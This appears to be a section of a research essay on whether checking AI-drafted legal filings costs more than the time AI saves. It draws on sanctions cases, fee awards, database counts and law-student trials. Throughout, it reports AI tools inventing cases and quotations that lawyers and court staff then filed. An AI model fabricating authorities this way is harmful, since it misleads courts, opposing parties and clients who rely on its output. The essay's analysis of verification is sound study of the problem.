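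After Aycock raised the problem, Ridgeway arranged a review of every citation her side had filed since the case reached Mississippi. The review turned up misstatements of law, a fake quotation and a second citation of one of the invented cases. The review must have taken far longer than six lookups, but Aycock gives no figure.

Withers also shows how easily such errors escape notice. Each side had good reason to attack the other's brief, yet the lawyers learned that their filings contained invented cases only when Aycock told them. A judge who had relied on the parties to check each other would have missed all six invented cases. In Mata, by contrast, the opposing lawyers found the problem within two weeks.

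### An order to check, and two other filings

In Evans v. Robertson, a copyright and defamation suit in Michigan, neither party had a lawyer, and both had filed inaccurate citations by September 2025. That month, Magistrate Judge Elizabeth Stafford's (2025) *Order Directing Alternate Service, Extending the Summons, and Resolving Miscellaneous Motions* required each of them to state in every future filing that they had personally checked each citation, that it was accurate, and that it supported the point. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reprinted the judge's warning, which included possible harsher sanctions.

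Danielle Robertson, the defendant in *Evans v. Robertson* (2025), submitted four filings with false citations. She corrected the citations and said she had not meant to mislead the court. In the sanctions ruling of 20 November 2025, Judge Judith Levy credited her with honesty and taking responsibility but still found sanctions appropriate.

The order ruled out one explanation, that she didn't know she was supposed to check, but left others open. Looking up a case takes minutes, but Stafford had also demanded confirmation that each source supported its claim, and someone without legal training may find that hard even after reading the decision. In July 2026 a federal judge in Ann Arbor struck four filings by litigants without lawyers for containing false citations despite repeated warnings and earlier sanctions. Some citations supported the opposite of what the filings claimed, Mealey's reported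 in *Judge Strikes 4 Filings After Repeated Errors, 'Factitious Citations'* (2026).

In 2025, a federal judge found that 12 of the 19 citations in a brief in an Arizona Social Security case were defective. Some of the cases didn't exist, while others were real but did not support what the lawyer had written. Looking up all 19 citations to check that the cases existed would have caught only the made-up ones.

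A filing in a New Mexico murder appeal misstated the facts rather than the law by referring to invented witnesses. A legal database wouldn't help catch that, but searching the trial transcript for a name takes moments. Checking whether a summary of real testimony is fair takes much longer, because the checker has to read the testimony. A lawyer preparing the appeal by hand would have had to read it too.

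### Could the missing checks have been too expensive?

In most of these cases, the missing check would have taken little time. At the two minutes per lookup assumed earlier, looking up the six invented cases in Withers would take 12 minutes. The lawyers did not know which six to look for, so a fair estimate has to cover every citation. Even so, the break-even point in the ten-hour brief example was 24 minutes per citation, twelve times as long as a lookup.

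Developers can also run a whole brief against CourtListener's more than 18 million citations at once, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A citation that isn't found there may still be genuine, but its absence is a reason to be suspicious and ask about it.

So an invented case in a filing usually shows that someone skipped a quick check or, like Schwartz, disregarded its result. It doesn't show that checking would have taken more work than writing the brief by hand. There are two complications, however.

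A quick check can reveal a problem that takes a long time to fix. If Schwartz had accepted that Varghese didn't exist, he would have had to drop the argument or research it by hand, in a database that his firm didn't have. In the break-even condition, checking ($V$) would have taken little time, but repair ($R$) would have taken nearly as long as doing the whole job by hand ($H$). AI would have wasted his time even though its output was easy to check. The prospect of that extra work would also have given him a motive not to look too closely. By contrast, if Williams was right that her legal claims were correct and only the citations were false, she would just have needed to find real cases for the same points.

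The database also leaves out lawyers who checked AI drafts successfully, and their experience matters most here. One lawyer might find a draft full of errors and write the brief by hand, losing time by using AI. Another might check a good draft in an hour and save a day. Both file sound briefs, so no judge writes about their use of AI. Charlotin can collect only the filings where checking failed, so adding entries can't show how often successful checking was worthwhile.

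Real cases that are falsely described are better evidence than fake ones that checking can take too long. Hicks recommends the lookup tool for fake cases, but for misstated ones she can recommend only careful reading. Reading 25 decisions can fill a working day, and a busy lawyer might well look up all 25 without reading them. The Delaware lawyer answered a second complaint about his brief by saying that the authorities "are real", and he seems to have thought that was enough. Brinsa describes a government lawyer who instead told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake.

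In LNU v. Blanche, decided in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers. The law firm Steptoe reported that the ruling makes clear that a lawyer who has confirmed a case is real must still read it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law.

Even then, a misdescribed case doesn't prove that reading took too much work. Someone who checks nothing will file misdescribed cases along with invented ones, as the Arizona brief suggests. Stronger evidence would be a brief in which every case exists but several don't support the text. A lawyer who looked up the cases without reading them would produce such a brief, but so would one who used a research tool that retrieves real cases and checked nothing. To tell them apart, a judge would have to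 ask what the lawyer opened and for how long, and judges rarely need to know that to decide on a sanction.

Some errors would rarely appear in the database. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Finding such a mistake takes a lawyer who knows the case, and an opponent who notices it has no reason to complain.

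### The missing denominator

When the Fifth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) sanctioned a lawyer in February 2026, it counted 239 American lawyer cases in Charlotin's database and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Eight months later, Vaquill counted 587 such cases. These counts don't establish whether a given filing had become more likely to contain an invented case.

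The number of entries in a period is roughly

$$N = F \times e \times d \times c$$

where $F$ is the number of filings written with AI, $e$ the share that still contain a hallucination after whatever checking took place, $d$ the chance that a court notices one and writes about it, and $c$ the chance that Charlotin finds the decision. Only $N$ is known.

Entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's database rose about fifteenfold, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. This could happen without any change in the error rate per filing. For example, entries would rise fifteenfold if AI-assisted filings tripled, courts became twice as likely to notice and write about an error, and Charlotin became two and a half times as likely to find the decision. These figures are invented, but all three increases are plausible because more lawyers were using AI, judges had read about Mata, and Charlotin started his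 database in the middle of the period.

The same caution applies to the recent fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He told her, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." If AI use kept growing while courts stayed equally alert, the error rate per filing fell faster than the number of recorded cases.

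However, part of the fall may disappear as older decisions are added to the database. It grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its entries date from the fourth quarter. If both figures were equally up to date, at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters. The counts for the latest quarters will probably keep rising for some time.

Courts also issue decisions months after the filings they discuss. The city of Aberdeen first cited an invented case in a filing in November 2025, and Aycock ruled in June 2026. Decisions from early 2026 therefore partly reflect the models and habits of 2025, and a count by filing date could peak earlier than one by decision date. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement across ChatGPT versions up to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The near-zero rates on Thai statutes come from later models, which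 is consistent with Charlotin's explanation for a fall during 2026 but doesn't prove it.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a report by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of one in about 41,000. The rate per filing is lower still, because those 40 million cases contain some 200 million filings. Clio says the true rate is almost certainly higher than the documented one, because some bad citations go unnoticed.

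The bigger problem is that most of those 200 million filings could not have contained a case invented by AI. Many are routine forms or notices that cite no decisions, and many others were written without AI. If one in a hundred were an AI-assisted brief citing case law, there would be 2 million relevant filings, with one documented hallucination for about every 2,100 of them. If courts also caught and recorded only a tenth of the errors, the rate would be about one in 210. Both assumptions are guesses, and together they raise the rate per filing about a thousandfold.

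But even one in 210 is far below the roughly 82% chance, estimated earlier, that an unchecked GPT-5.1 draft with 25 citations contains a fabrication. Perhaps most lawyers check their citations, use tools that search for real cases, or cite few cases. Or perhaps courts catch much less than a tenth of fabrications. The database is consistent with all of these explanations, which imply different amounts of checking.

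Comparisons between groups have the same gap. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that plaintiffs usually submitted the tainted filings. Plaintiffs may use AI more often, check less, or face opponents who check more. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many AI-assisted filings each side makes.

### What would settle it

To find out whether the error rate is rising, researchers would have to randomly sample briefs filed before and after AI drafting became common and check every citation. They could not rely on the errors judges happen to notice. The earlier briefs would provide a baseline, because lawyers mistyped volume numbers and misread cases long before ChatGPT. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) highlights a similar large-scale study of nonexistent citations in the research literature.

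The sample would have to be large. Suppose one brief in 200 contains an invented case and the rate then rises by half, to three in 400. An 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level would require about 15,600 briefs from each period. If each brief cites 20 cases, that is 312,000 citations per period. Software could look up most of them, but CourtListener had no match for about one in ten citations in the older appeal briefs that the Princeton researchers collected. At that rate, 31,200 citations per period would need checking by hand, which would take 1,040 hours at two minutes each. State courts hear the vast majority of American cases but would be harder still to study because, as Hicks notes, they have no single collection of filings like the federal one.

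Such a survey would give the error rate for all briefs. To get the rate for AI-assisted briefs, the researchers would need to know which ones involved AI. Lawyers could be required to disclose it, but those who skip the checks may be the least likely to comply, so an anonymous survey of the sampled lawyers might work better. It could ask what they checked, how many minutes it took and how often they abandoned an AI draft. It would also include lawyers who never appear in Charlotin's database. To find misdescribed cases, legally trained readers would have to check the citations against the decisions. At 20 minutes each, even 1,000 citations would take 333 hours.

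## Who pays when the author does not check

When an author saves time by filing a draft unchecked, opponents, law clerks and judges often have to spend their own time checking it later. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint about unchecked AI work in law, education and other fields, likens this shifted work to a debt that one person runs up and someone else often repays.

An error in the final text causes a loss $L$. The author bears part of it, perhaps as a fine or a lost client, and the people who receive the filing bear the rest. An author who ignores the recipients' share may correctly conclude that AI saves him time, even if the total cost to everyone is higher than if he had worked by hand.

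In American litigation each side normally pays its own lawyers, but a judge can order a lawyer who cited invented cases to pay the legal fees that others incurred as a result. These awards roughly indicate what it costs recipients to check someone else's citations, although much of the money pays for other work.

### Three bills

In April 2025, lawyers for Jacquelyn Lacey, who was suing the insurer State Farm, filed a ten-page brief with 27 citations. A lawyer at the firm Ellis George had used AI tools to write an outline. Lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, worked the outline into the brief without checking the citations or knowing that he had used AI. About nine of the citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

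The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired judge serving as special master, an outsider whom a court appoints to handle part of a case. Special masters bill for their time, unlike salaried judges, so Wilner's order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) gives a dollar figure for the work of handling a bad brief, which usually has none. He calculated that dealing with the false citations had cost about $26,100. State Farm had advanced the money, and Wilner told the two law firms to pay it back. State Farm's lawyers had also charged nearly $25,000 for writing their own brief and attending the sanctions hearing. Wilner awarded $5,000 of that, which brought the total to $31,100.

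The bankrupt Jackson Hospital in Alabama owed money to a former supplier, whose lawyer, Cassie Preston, argued that the hospital held its Medicare payments in trust for her client. The judge rejected the argument, and Preston filed a motion asking him to reconsider without checking the citations in it. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (2025) describes how the hospital's lawyers and its lender's lawyers each compiled a list of citations in the motion that were invented, misquoted or irrelevant. The judge, who had already come to doubt Preston's citations, also checked the motion independently.

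The lender's lawyers asked for $35,227.20 and the hospital's lawyers for $20,494. Preston's firm, Gordon Rees, paid the full $55,721.20 without contesting it, so the judge did not have to decide whether the fees were reasonable. Preston's colleagues also spent time checking her other work. The firm listed about 2,700 documents she had prepared, and a partner picked out the court filings, checked their citations and found another AI fabrication, in a Georgia case.

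The third example comes from a trademark suit in New York. On Friday, 20 June 2025, Steven Feldman filed a brief for one of the defendants, Affable Avenue. By Sunday Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, had emailed him a list of the errors. At least 13 of the cases he cited didn't exist, and eight real ones lacked the quotations Feldman had attributed to them. Feldman replied by asking MacMull to "run" a corrected version. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Opinion and Order* (2026), took this to mean he wanted MacMull to check the citations for him. MacMull refused, and minutes later Feldman phoned to ask again.

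Feldman filed false citations twice more, once in his answer to Failla's order to explain the earlier ones. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, which lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct. That October she ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, she noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

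Clients can lose more than anyone. Wilner wrote that Lacey was clearly not at fault, but he struck her briefs and refused her the documents she wanted from State Farm.

UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes five other awards of similar size from December 2025 to March 2026, ranging from just over $30,000 to more than $94,000.

### Feldman's argument about databases

Few lawyers in these cases have told a judge that checking cost too much, but Feldman came close. He told MacMull that he had dropped a research subscription because of its "prohibitive cost" and so couldn't verify some citations. At the hearing he conceded that he could use Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association's law library, but said he "didn't have the time" to go before filing the brief. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review instead.

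The complaint about access has some merit. In a letter to Failla, the Law Office of Steven A. Feldman & Associates (2025) described a Westlaw opinion that did not appear on the public docket as cited. Only a copy from another lawyer showed that the citation had the wrong date.

Failla accepted that not everyone has access to these databases but called the point a red herring. The case Feldman had meant to cite in his last filing was in the official reports, and he had cited it correctly earlier in the same lawsuit. She also held that a lawyer who can't verify a citation shouldn't use it. By Feldman's own count, his first brief cited 60 cases, 14 of them invented. At two minutes each, looking up all 60 would have taken two hours, plus the trip to the library. That time matters to a lawyer working to a deadline, but it is short compared with the time needed to write such a brief by hand.

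### Finding errors and fighting about them

The fees in these cases cover the time spent finding the false citations and the time lawyers and judges then spend deciding what to do about them. Only the first is comparable to $V$, the author's own checking cost.

In New York, finding the errors took MacMull a weekend at most. The dispute that followed took several rounds of letters, a hearing and a 33-page opinion, and Failla didn't settle the fees until almost 16 months after the first brief.

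Wilner received Lacey's brief at about noon and had emailed her lawyers about two false citations by shortly after four. His bill covers reading the successive versions of the brief, issuing orders, reading the responses, holding a hearing and writing the sanctions decision. Only the reading would have involved looking for errors. He doesn't give his hours or his rate, but even at $1,000 an hour, which is a guess, $26,100 would pay for about 26 hours. That is nearly three times the nine hours it would take to read all 27 decisions at 20 minutes each. The $5,000 for State Farm's lawyers is an even poorer measure of the cost of checking, because both sides filed their briefs at the same time and State Farm's lawyers wrote theirs without having seen the false citations.

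The Alabama fees also mix both kinds of work, since the lender's $35,227.20 covered its response to the motion, work on two later filings and its own request for sanctions. In a New York case that Bloomberg Government describes in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), magistrate judge Lee Dunst found that five cited cases didn't exist. He complained that he then had to survey the law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of resolving a routine procedural question.

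A $39,000 award is better evidence of the added cost of an error after a brief is filed than of the cost of checking the brief. Looking up Feldman's 60 citations would have cost about $600, assuming a rate of $300 an hour for illustration.

Fee awards also do not compensate everyone who has to check citations. In Whiting v. City of Athens, the Sixth Circuit said that false citations had forced it to verify every citation individually, but the fee award went to the opposing side. Awards also repay only readers who find a problem. A lawyer who suspects AI use and checks an opponent's 25 citations spends just as long if they are all sound, but she receives no award.

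Wilner found a partial remedy. The day after the brief arrived, he ordered one of Lacey's senior lawyers to personally review every citation and quotation and report any further problems under oath. This made Lacey's side do the checking it had skipped, and the resulting declarations helped expose the full extent of the errors. Earlier, when he had asked about only two citations, her lawyers had removed those two and sent the brief back with about half a dozen other errors still in it.

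### When the court misses the error

Wilner wrote that the brief "affirmatively misled" him. The authorities it cited had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and he looked them up to learn more, not because he suspected a problem. He had come close to including the invented material in an order, and he didn't discover most of the other errors that day. He could easily have missed a false citation on a point that interested him less.

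Courts have also issued faulty orders drafted with AI. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, admitted in October 2025 that their staff had used it. The orders misquoted state law, named people who had nothing to do with the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Both judges had signed the orders, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

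The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* recounts how two judges withdrew their rulings after litigants, rather than the courts, caught the errors. Wingate's chambers normally had several people review a draft, but this one went out before they had seen it. In a Reuters report carried by TribLive, Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission and that the draft had also skipped the usual review. Neither judge blamed the effort of checking.

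An invented case can enter the databases that people use for checking. A librarian at UNC Law Library noticed that after Castel attached the fictitious Varghese opinion to his ruling in Mata, Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text and linked the citations in it. Both publishers removed the text within days. As of June 2026, only one other court had cited Varghese, to warn about hallucinated cases while disciplining a lawyer.

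### What an author stands to lose

An author who looks only at his own costs will check a draft when

$$C < q \times S$$

where $C$ is the cost of checking, $q$ is the chance that he will be penalised if he doesn't, and $S$ is the size of the penalty. The chance $q$ depends both on how likely the draft is to contain an error and on how likely someone is to catch it.

Suppose an unchecked brief carries a 20% chance of a $5,000 fine. That was the top of the usual range when Dunst surveyed sanctions in April 2025, and some fines are still lower. A Connecticut judge fined a lawyer $3,500 for two motions full of AI errors in a trademark dispute, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors In Taco TM Beef*. Checking is then worth up to $1,000 to the author. If his time costs $300 an hour, he will look up 25 citations at two minutes each, which costs $250, but he won't spend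 eight hours reading the decisions, which costs $2,400.

Once the lawyer has looked up every citation, he has less reason to read the decisions. The lookups remove the invented cases, which are the errors that opponents and judges find most easily. If the remaining chance of a fine is 5%, reading the decisions is worth only $250 to him, and the fine would have to reach $48,000 before eight hours of reading paid for itself. A small fine therefore encourages lawyers to confirm that cases exist but gives them little reason to read them.

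As AI errors become rarer, the lookup stops being worth its cost to the author before it stops being worth it to everyone combined. Say that 4% of drafts contain an invented case and a quarter of those lead to a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is then $50 per brief, less than the $250 lookup costs. But if each discovery also costs opponents and the court $30,000, the expected loss to everyone is $350 per brief, and the lookup would be worth doing. The best argument for fee awards is that the author faces the whole $350 when a judge makes him pay the other side's fees as well as a fine. These awards often cover only part of the loss, though. In Lacey, Wilner awarded State Farm a fifth of what its lawyers had charged.

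The calculation leaves out things that matter to lawyers, such as their reputation, licence and duty to the client. It also assumes that they weigh the risks. After MacMull's email, Feldman knew that other people were examining his citations closely. His chance of getting caught had risen sharply, but he still filed false ones. Preston filed two more documents with false citations after her opponents had complained, less than ninety minutes before the hearing. A larger penalty may do little to deter people who behave like this.

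### What court rules change

Many courts have responded with rules about checking. Some judges issue standing orders, which apply to every case before them, and some require filers to certify that they verified their citations or to disclose that they used AI.

Since 15 June 2026, Florida has treated anyone who signs a court filing as representing that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and an accompanying rule change. The rule also covers people without lawyers, and judges can punish violations with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. It replaces a mix of local requirements, and local courts may no longer impose their own rules on disclosing AI use or certifying accuracy.

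An older part of the same rule requires signers only to believe, to the best of their knowledge, that there are good grounds for the document. The new clause has no such qualification, so a signer who sincerely trusted a chatbot's incorrect citation has still made a false representation. The clause is less clear about whether a real case cited for something it doesn't support counts as "accurately cited". The policy Gordon Rees adopted after the Alabama motion is more explicit, requiring lawyers to confirm that citations "reflect what the cases actually say".

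None of this reduces the work of checking. A certification can remind people to check, and it prevents them from claiming they didn't know they had to. It may also make a penalty more likely, because the judge doesn't have to hear arguments about what the filer believed.

There is little evidence that such rules work. Danielle Robertson, the Michigan defendant, submitted false citations although the court had ordered her to certify each one. Gordon Rees had required its lawyers to verify AI output since June 2023, two years before Preston's motion. The Southern District of Texas warned lawyers in May 2025 to check what AI produced, and that July one of its judges sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which opposing counsel had supplied. These are all failures, and the record doesn't show the people who heeded such a warning. UIC Law Library counted more than 220 federal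 cases in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 367 in all of 2025. Penalties were growing during that time, but there might have been more cases without them.

Florida offers a better test because, before June 2026, some of its judicial circuits required certification and others didn't, while all of them applied the same state law. Researchers could compare the rates of invented citations in the two groups before and after the local orders.

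Courts could also screen documents when they are filed. *AI Debt* proposes automated citation tests, and an electronic filing system could look up each citation and hold back any it can't find. This would almost certainly detect nonexistent cases, and most filers would presumably run the same lookup first. But if a free database lacks about one genuine citation in ten, as Liu and colleagues found for older appeal briefs, a typical brief with 25 citations would trigger two or three false alarms. Court staff would have to resolve them unless the filer had to attach a copy of each missing decision, which would return that work to the author. The screening would not catch real cases that a brief misdescribes.

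### A duty older than AI

Many judges would object to treating verification as a new burden. Lawyers had to check their citations long before ChatGPT, and Rule 11 applies regardless of how they wrote the brief. Failla cited an appeals court's holding that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. When Feldman promised new "database reconciliation procedures", she replied in an earlier order that "[m]ost lawyers simply call this 'conducting legal research'" (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Counsel, You've Suddenly Gone All Literary on Me*).

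This is right about who is responsible. It also means that we can't fairly credit AI with time saved by skipping reading that the duty already required. Litigators who copied citations from old templates without reading them were already shifting the work of checking onto their readers.

But the duty used to be harder to neglect completely, because even a citation copied from an old template nearly always led to a real case. AI lets an author produce 27 citations without anyone having opened a single case. The author's duty hasn't changed, but a judge reading the brief can no longer assume that the cases exist.

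## Whether lawyers still save time after checking

AI may not save a lawyer any time once she has done all the checking her duty requires. Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Auckland, argued in October 2025 that this will often happen, and called it the verification-value paradox.

### The case for a negligible gain

He begins with what he calls the reality flaw. In the passages LLRX quotes, he says a model reduces its training data to patterns without learning the facts behind them, so nothing ties its output to what is true. As evidence, he cites *Hallucination-Free?*, which found that legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. According to Slaw's critique, such studies are out of date. That is fair, but a lower error rate mostly reduces the number of errors lawyers have to fix, and they still have about as many citations to look up.

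In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj (2025) also argues that AI models lack transparency, because the user sees a question and an answer but not how the model got from one to the other. In his view, if a model has no conception of reality, its users need to see its working. Lawyers must also be honest and not mislead the court, so he concludes that they have to "exhaustively verify" anything a model produces.

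He then subtracts the cost of checking from the savings:

$$\text{net value} = \text{efficiency gain} - \text{verification cost}$$

The efficiency gain includes savings in time, salaries and other resources. The verification cost is what a firm spends on checking the output by hand for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Comparing the two is similar to applying the break-even condition, but without separate terms for repairs and for errors the check misses.

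Austin (2026), in *Verification-Value Paradox*, sums up the paradox with this equation, which would hold for any tool, even one that saved a great deal of time. The paradox also depends on Yuvaraj's claim that every increase in efficiency brings a corresponding increase in verification work. He argues that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm their clients, and the more important checking becomes. He calls this a hypothesis. If it is right, the net value of AI will often be negligible in research, drafting and document review, though he accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts. He doesn't expect automated checkers to solve the problem, since they may have the same two flaws.

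### Where the argument is weak

The premises show that lawyers have to check AI output, but not that checking uses up the time saved. If saving ten hours creates six hours of checking, and saving twenty creates twelve, checking grows in proportion to the time saved, yet the lawyer still keeps 40% of the gain. The net value is negligible only if checking takes nearly as long as the time saved. Yuvaraj's paper is normative and measures neither the time saved nor the time spent checking.

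The Slaw critique criticizes this lack of timings but supplies none. It says that a first draft of "say 60% quality" saves meaningful time because editing is faster than writing. That is plausible for a draft whose faults are visible, such as a clumsy structure, but less so if the other 40% consists of false statements that look true.

It is also doubtful that high stakes make checking AI output slower than doing the work by hand. Higher stakes justify more checking, but they don't make any particular check take longer. They also lead a careful lawyer to spend more time on a brief she writes herself.

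How much the lack of transparency matters depends on the task. A reader can check a brief against the decisions it cites without knowing how the writer arrived at the argument. If AI sorts 10,000 documents into relevant and irrelevant ones, a lawyer may have only the document itself to check each label against. But as *From Process to Evidence* points out, the set of documents is fixed, so lawyers can use statistics to measure how reliable the sorting is. If a lawyer reads 300 randomly chosen documents from the rejected pile and finds none relevant, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the pile is relevant. Document review is on Yuvaraj's list, but it may be one of the easier tasks to verify. Lawyers can't verify a brief by sampling its citations, because finding that 24 are sound doesn't show that the 25th is.

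Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may review less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Lawyers seldom have such a basis, and the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks aren't available, so a cautious lawyer may still do as Yuvaraj recommends.

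Slaw also argues that checking is part of a lawyer's job, since lawyers already review memos by junior colleagues, summaries of evidence and expert reports. This is a good answer when a junior would otherwise write the draft, because the partner reviews it either way and the firm saves the junior's hours. But the partner has to check more of an AI draft, because nobody has opened the cases it cites, as a junior who has done her work properly would have.

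The paradox is most plausible for court filings. In Law Journal Newsletters, Leigh Vickery of the company Level Legal accepts it but says that checking is a small burden for low-stakes tasks and a large one for core legal work. According to a critical article in Slaw, the 28-page paper gives only a paragraph to lawyers who handle transactions or work in-house and never go to court. Even the commenter who defended Yuvaraj under that article says the paradox exists in many situations but not all. Still, lawyers who draft contracts seem to find checking burdensome. In LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), 35% of respondents named easier verification as the change that would most increase their use of AI, and 21% named better accuracy.

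An example from medicine shows how a good AI draft can fail to save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-written reports on 24 cases and rated them 4.86 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant their own usual standard. But they reported no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify them in full. These findings are ratings from three people, not measured times.

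### Five trials with law students

The main evidence comes from five controlled trials that timed law students doing legal work with and without AI. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools in late 2024: OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before drafting. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a later trial in which Schwarcz and three colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

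The other two trials concern reading rather than writing. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested AI summaries and AI highlighting of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond.

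| Trial | Students | AI | Task | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 60 | GPT-4 | Four drafting tasks | 11.8% to 32.1% less | Between 0.07 lower and 0.24 higher on a 4-point scale |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | 127 | o1-preview, Vincent AI | Six tasks typical of junior lawyers | Quality per minute up 50% to 130% in five tasks | Higher |
| Minnesota Law | About 100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Summarising a legal rule | Less | 50% to 70% higher |
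| Nielsen and colleagues | 206 | Summaries, highlighting | Answering questions about three complaints | 30% less with highlighting, no change with summaries | No measured change |
| Worledge and colleagues | 66 | Assistant that cites the case file | Checking legal requirements | 25.9% less | 6.0% more accurate |

All the models are out of date, and the output of better ones presumably needs fewer repairs. But reading a real decision takes as long as it did in 2023, so whether the students did that reading matters more than the models' age.

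### What the recorded time includes

In the GPT-4 trial, the largest time saving was on a contract and the smallest was on a client memo, the only task on which AI users got slightly lower grades. The students had several hours of training beforehand. Their recorded times include whatever checking they chose to do, which may be less than a court would expect.

Students could save this much time by not reading the decisions they cite. Choi and colleagues found a 24.1% saving for drafting a court complaint, which is 72 minutes if the task takes five hours by hand. If each decision takes 20 minutes to read, leaving four unread would alone save 80 minutes. This worry hardly applies to drafting contracts, which had the largest saving, because contracts cite few decisions or none.

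The productivity figures from *AI-Powered Lawyering* reflect quality as well as speed. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Michigan Law, 2025). The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), defines productivity as a quality score divided by the minutes the student reported spending. If quality had stayed the same, a 50% gain in productivity would have meant a third less time, and a 130% gain about 57% less. Quality rose, so the time savings were probably smaller.

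Quality per minute also rewards students who hand in work unchecked. Law professors scored each piece from 1 to 7, so even a worthless memo earned a point. A student who spends 60 minutes on a memo that scores 5 produces 0.083 points per minute. One who submits an AI draft unread after five minutes and gets the lowest score produces 0.2, more than twice as much by this measure. Accuracy was one of five equally weighted criteria, so an invented case that cut the accuracy score from 7 to 1 would lower the overall score by 1.2 points, even though a judge might strike the whole filing because of it.

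The hallucinations left in the students' work are better evidence of how well they checked. In the 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students who used o1-preview produced more hallucinations than students without AI, so at least some of them hadn't checked enough. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many as students without AI, so their gains didn't come from leaving in more invented material. This is the strongest drafting result against Yuvaraj's hypothesis, though it doesn't establish that the work of either the Vincent AI users or the students without AI was fit to file.

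Schwarcz, who worked on all three drafting trials, partly agrees with Yuvaraj. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, he says that reviewing AI-assisted work has in many contexts been slower than producing it directly, but that newer tools change this.

The Gemini trial made checking unusually easy. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains that students had up to 75 minutes to summarise an unfamiliar rule of property law, using only five sources that the researchers supplied. Students would have spotted an invented case at once, and they didn't have to search for missing ones. Everyone then wrote a memo without AI, applying the rule to new facts. The students who had used AI for the summary also did better on this memo, so they had apparently understood the rule and not just pasted in a summary.

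In the last stage, all the students had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. The students who wrote those strong memos knew the material and could compare each revision with their own text, but they still accepted harmful changes. Perhaps 20 minutes was too short for a proper comparison.

### A trial in which the task was checking

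The trial by Worledge and colleagues comes closest to timing a complete check, because checking was the whole task. The Los Angeles Superior Court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt collection cases. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages 55 pages and must meet more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

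Their assistant predicts whether a file meets each requirement and cites a quotation or table, highlighted in the original PDF. The students could accept or reject its recommendation. The researchers compared the students' answers with majority-vote labels from three trained annotators, so accepting a wrong recommendation lowered a student's accuracy. The students were still faster and more accurate with the assistant than without it. The gains were largest on requirements that took a lot of searching, where students spent up to 34% less time and made up to 62% fewer errors.

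The assistant saves time because finding a date in 55 pages takes much longer than confirming it once the page is open. It helps less when the evidence is missing, since the reviewer may have to search the whole file to confirm that. Everything she needs is in the file, whereas checking that a brief is complete means searching outside the file, which none of the drafting trials required.

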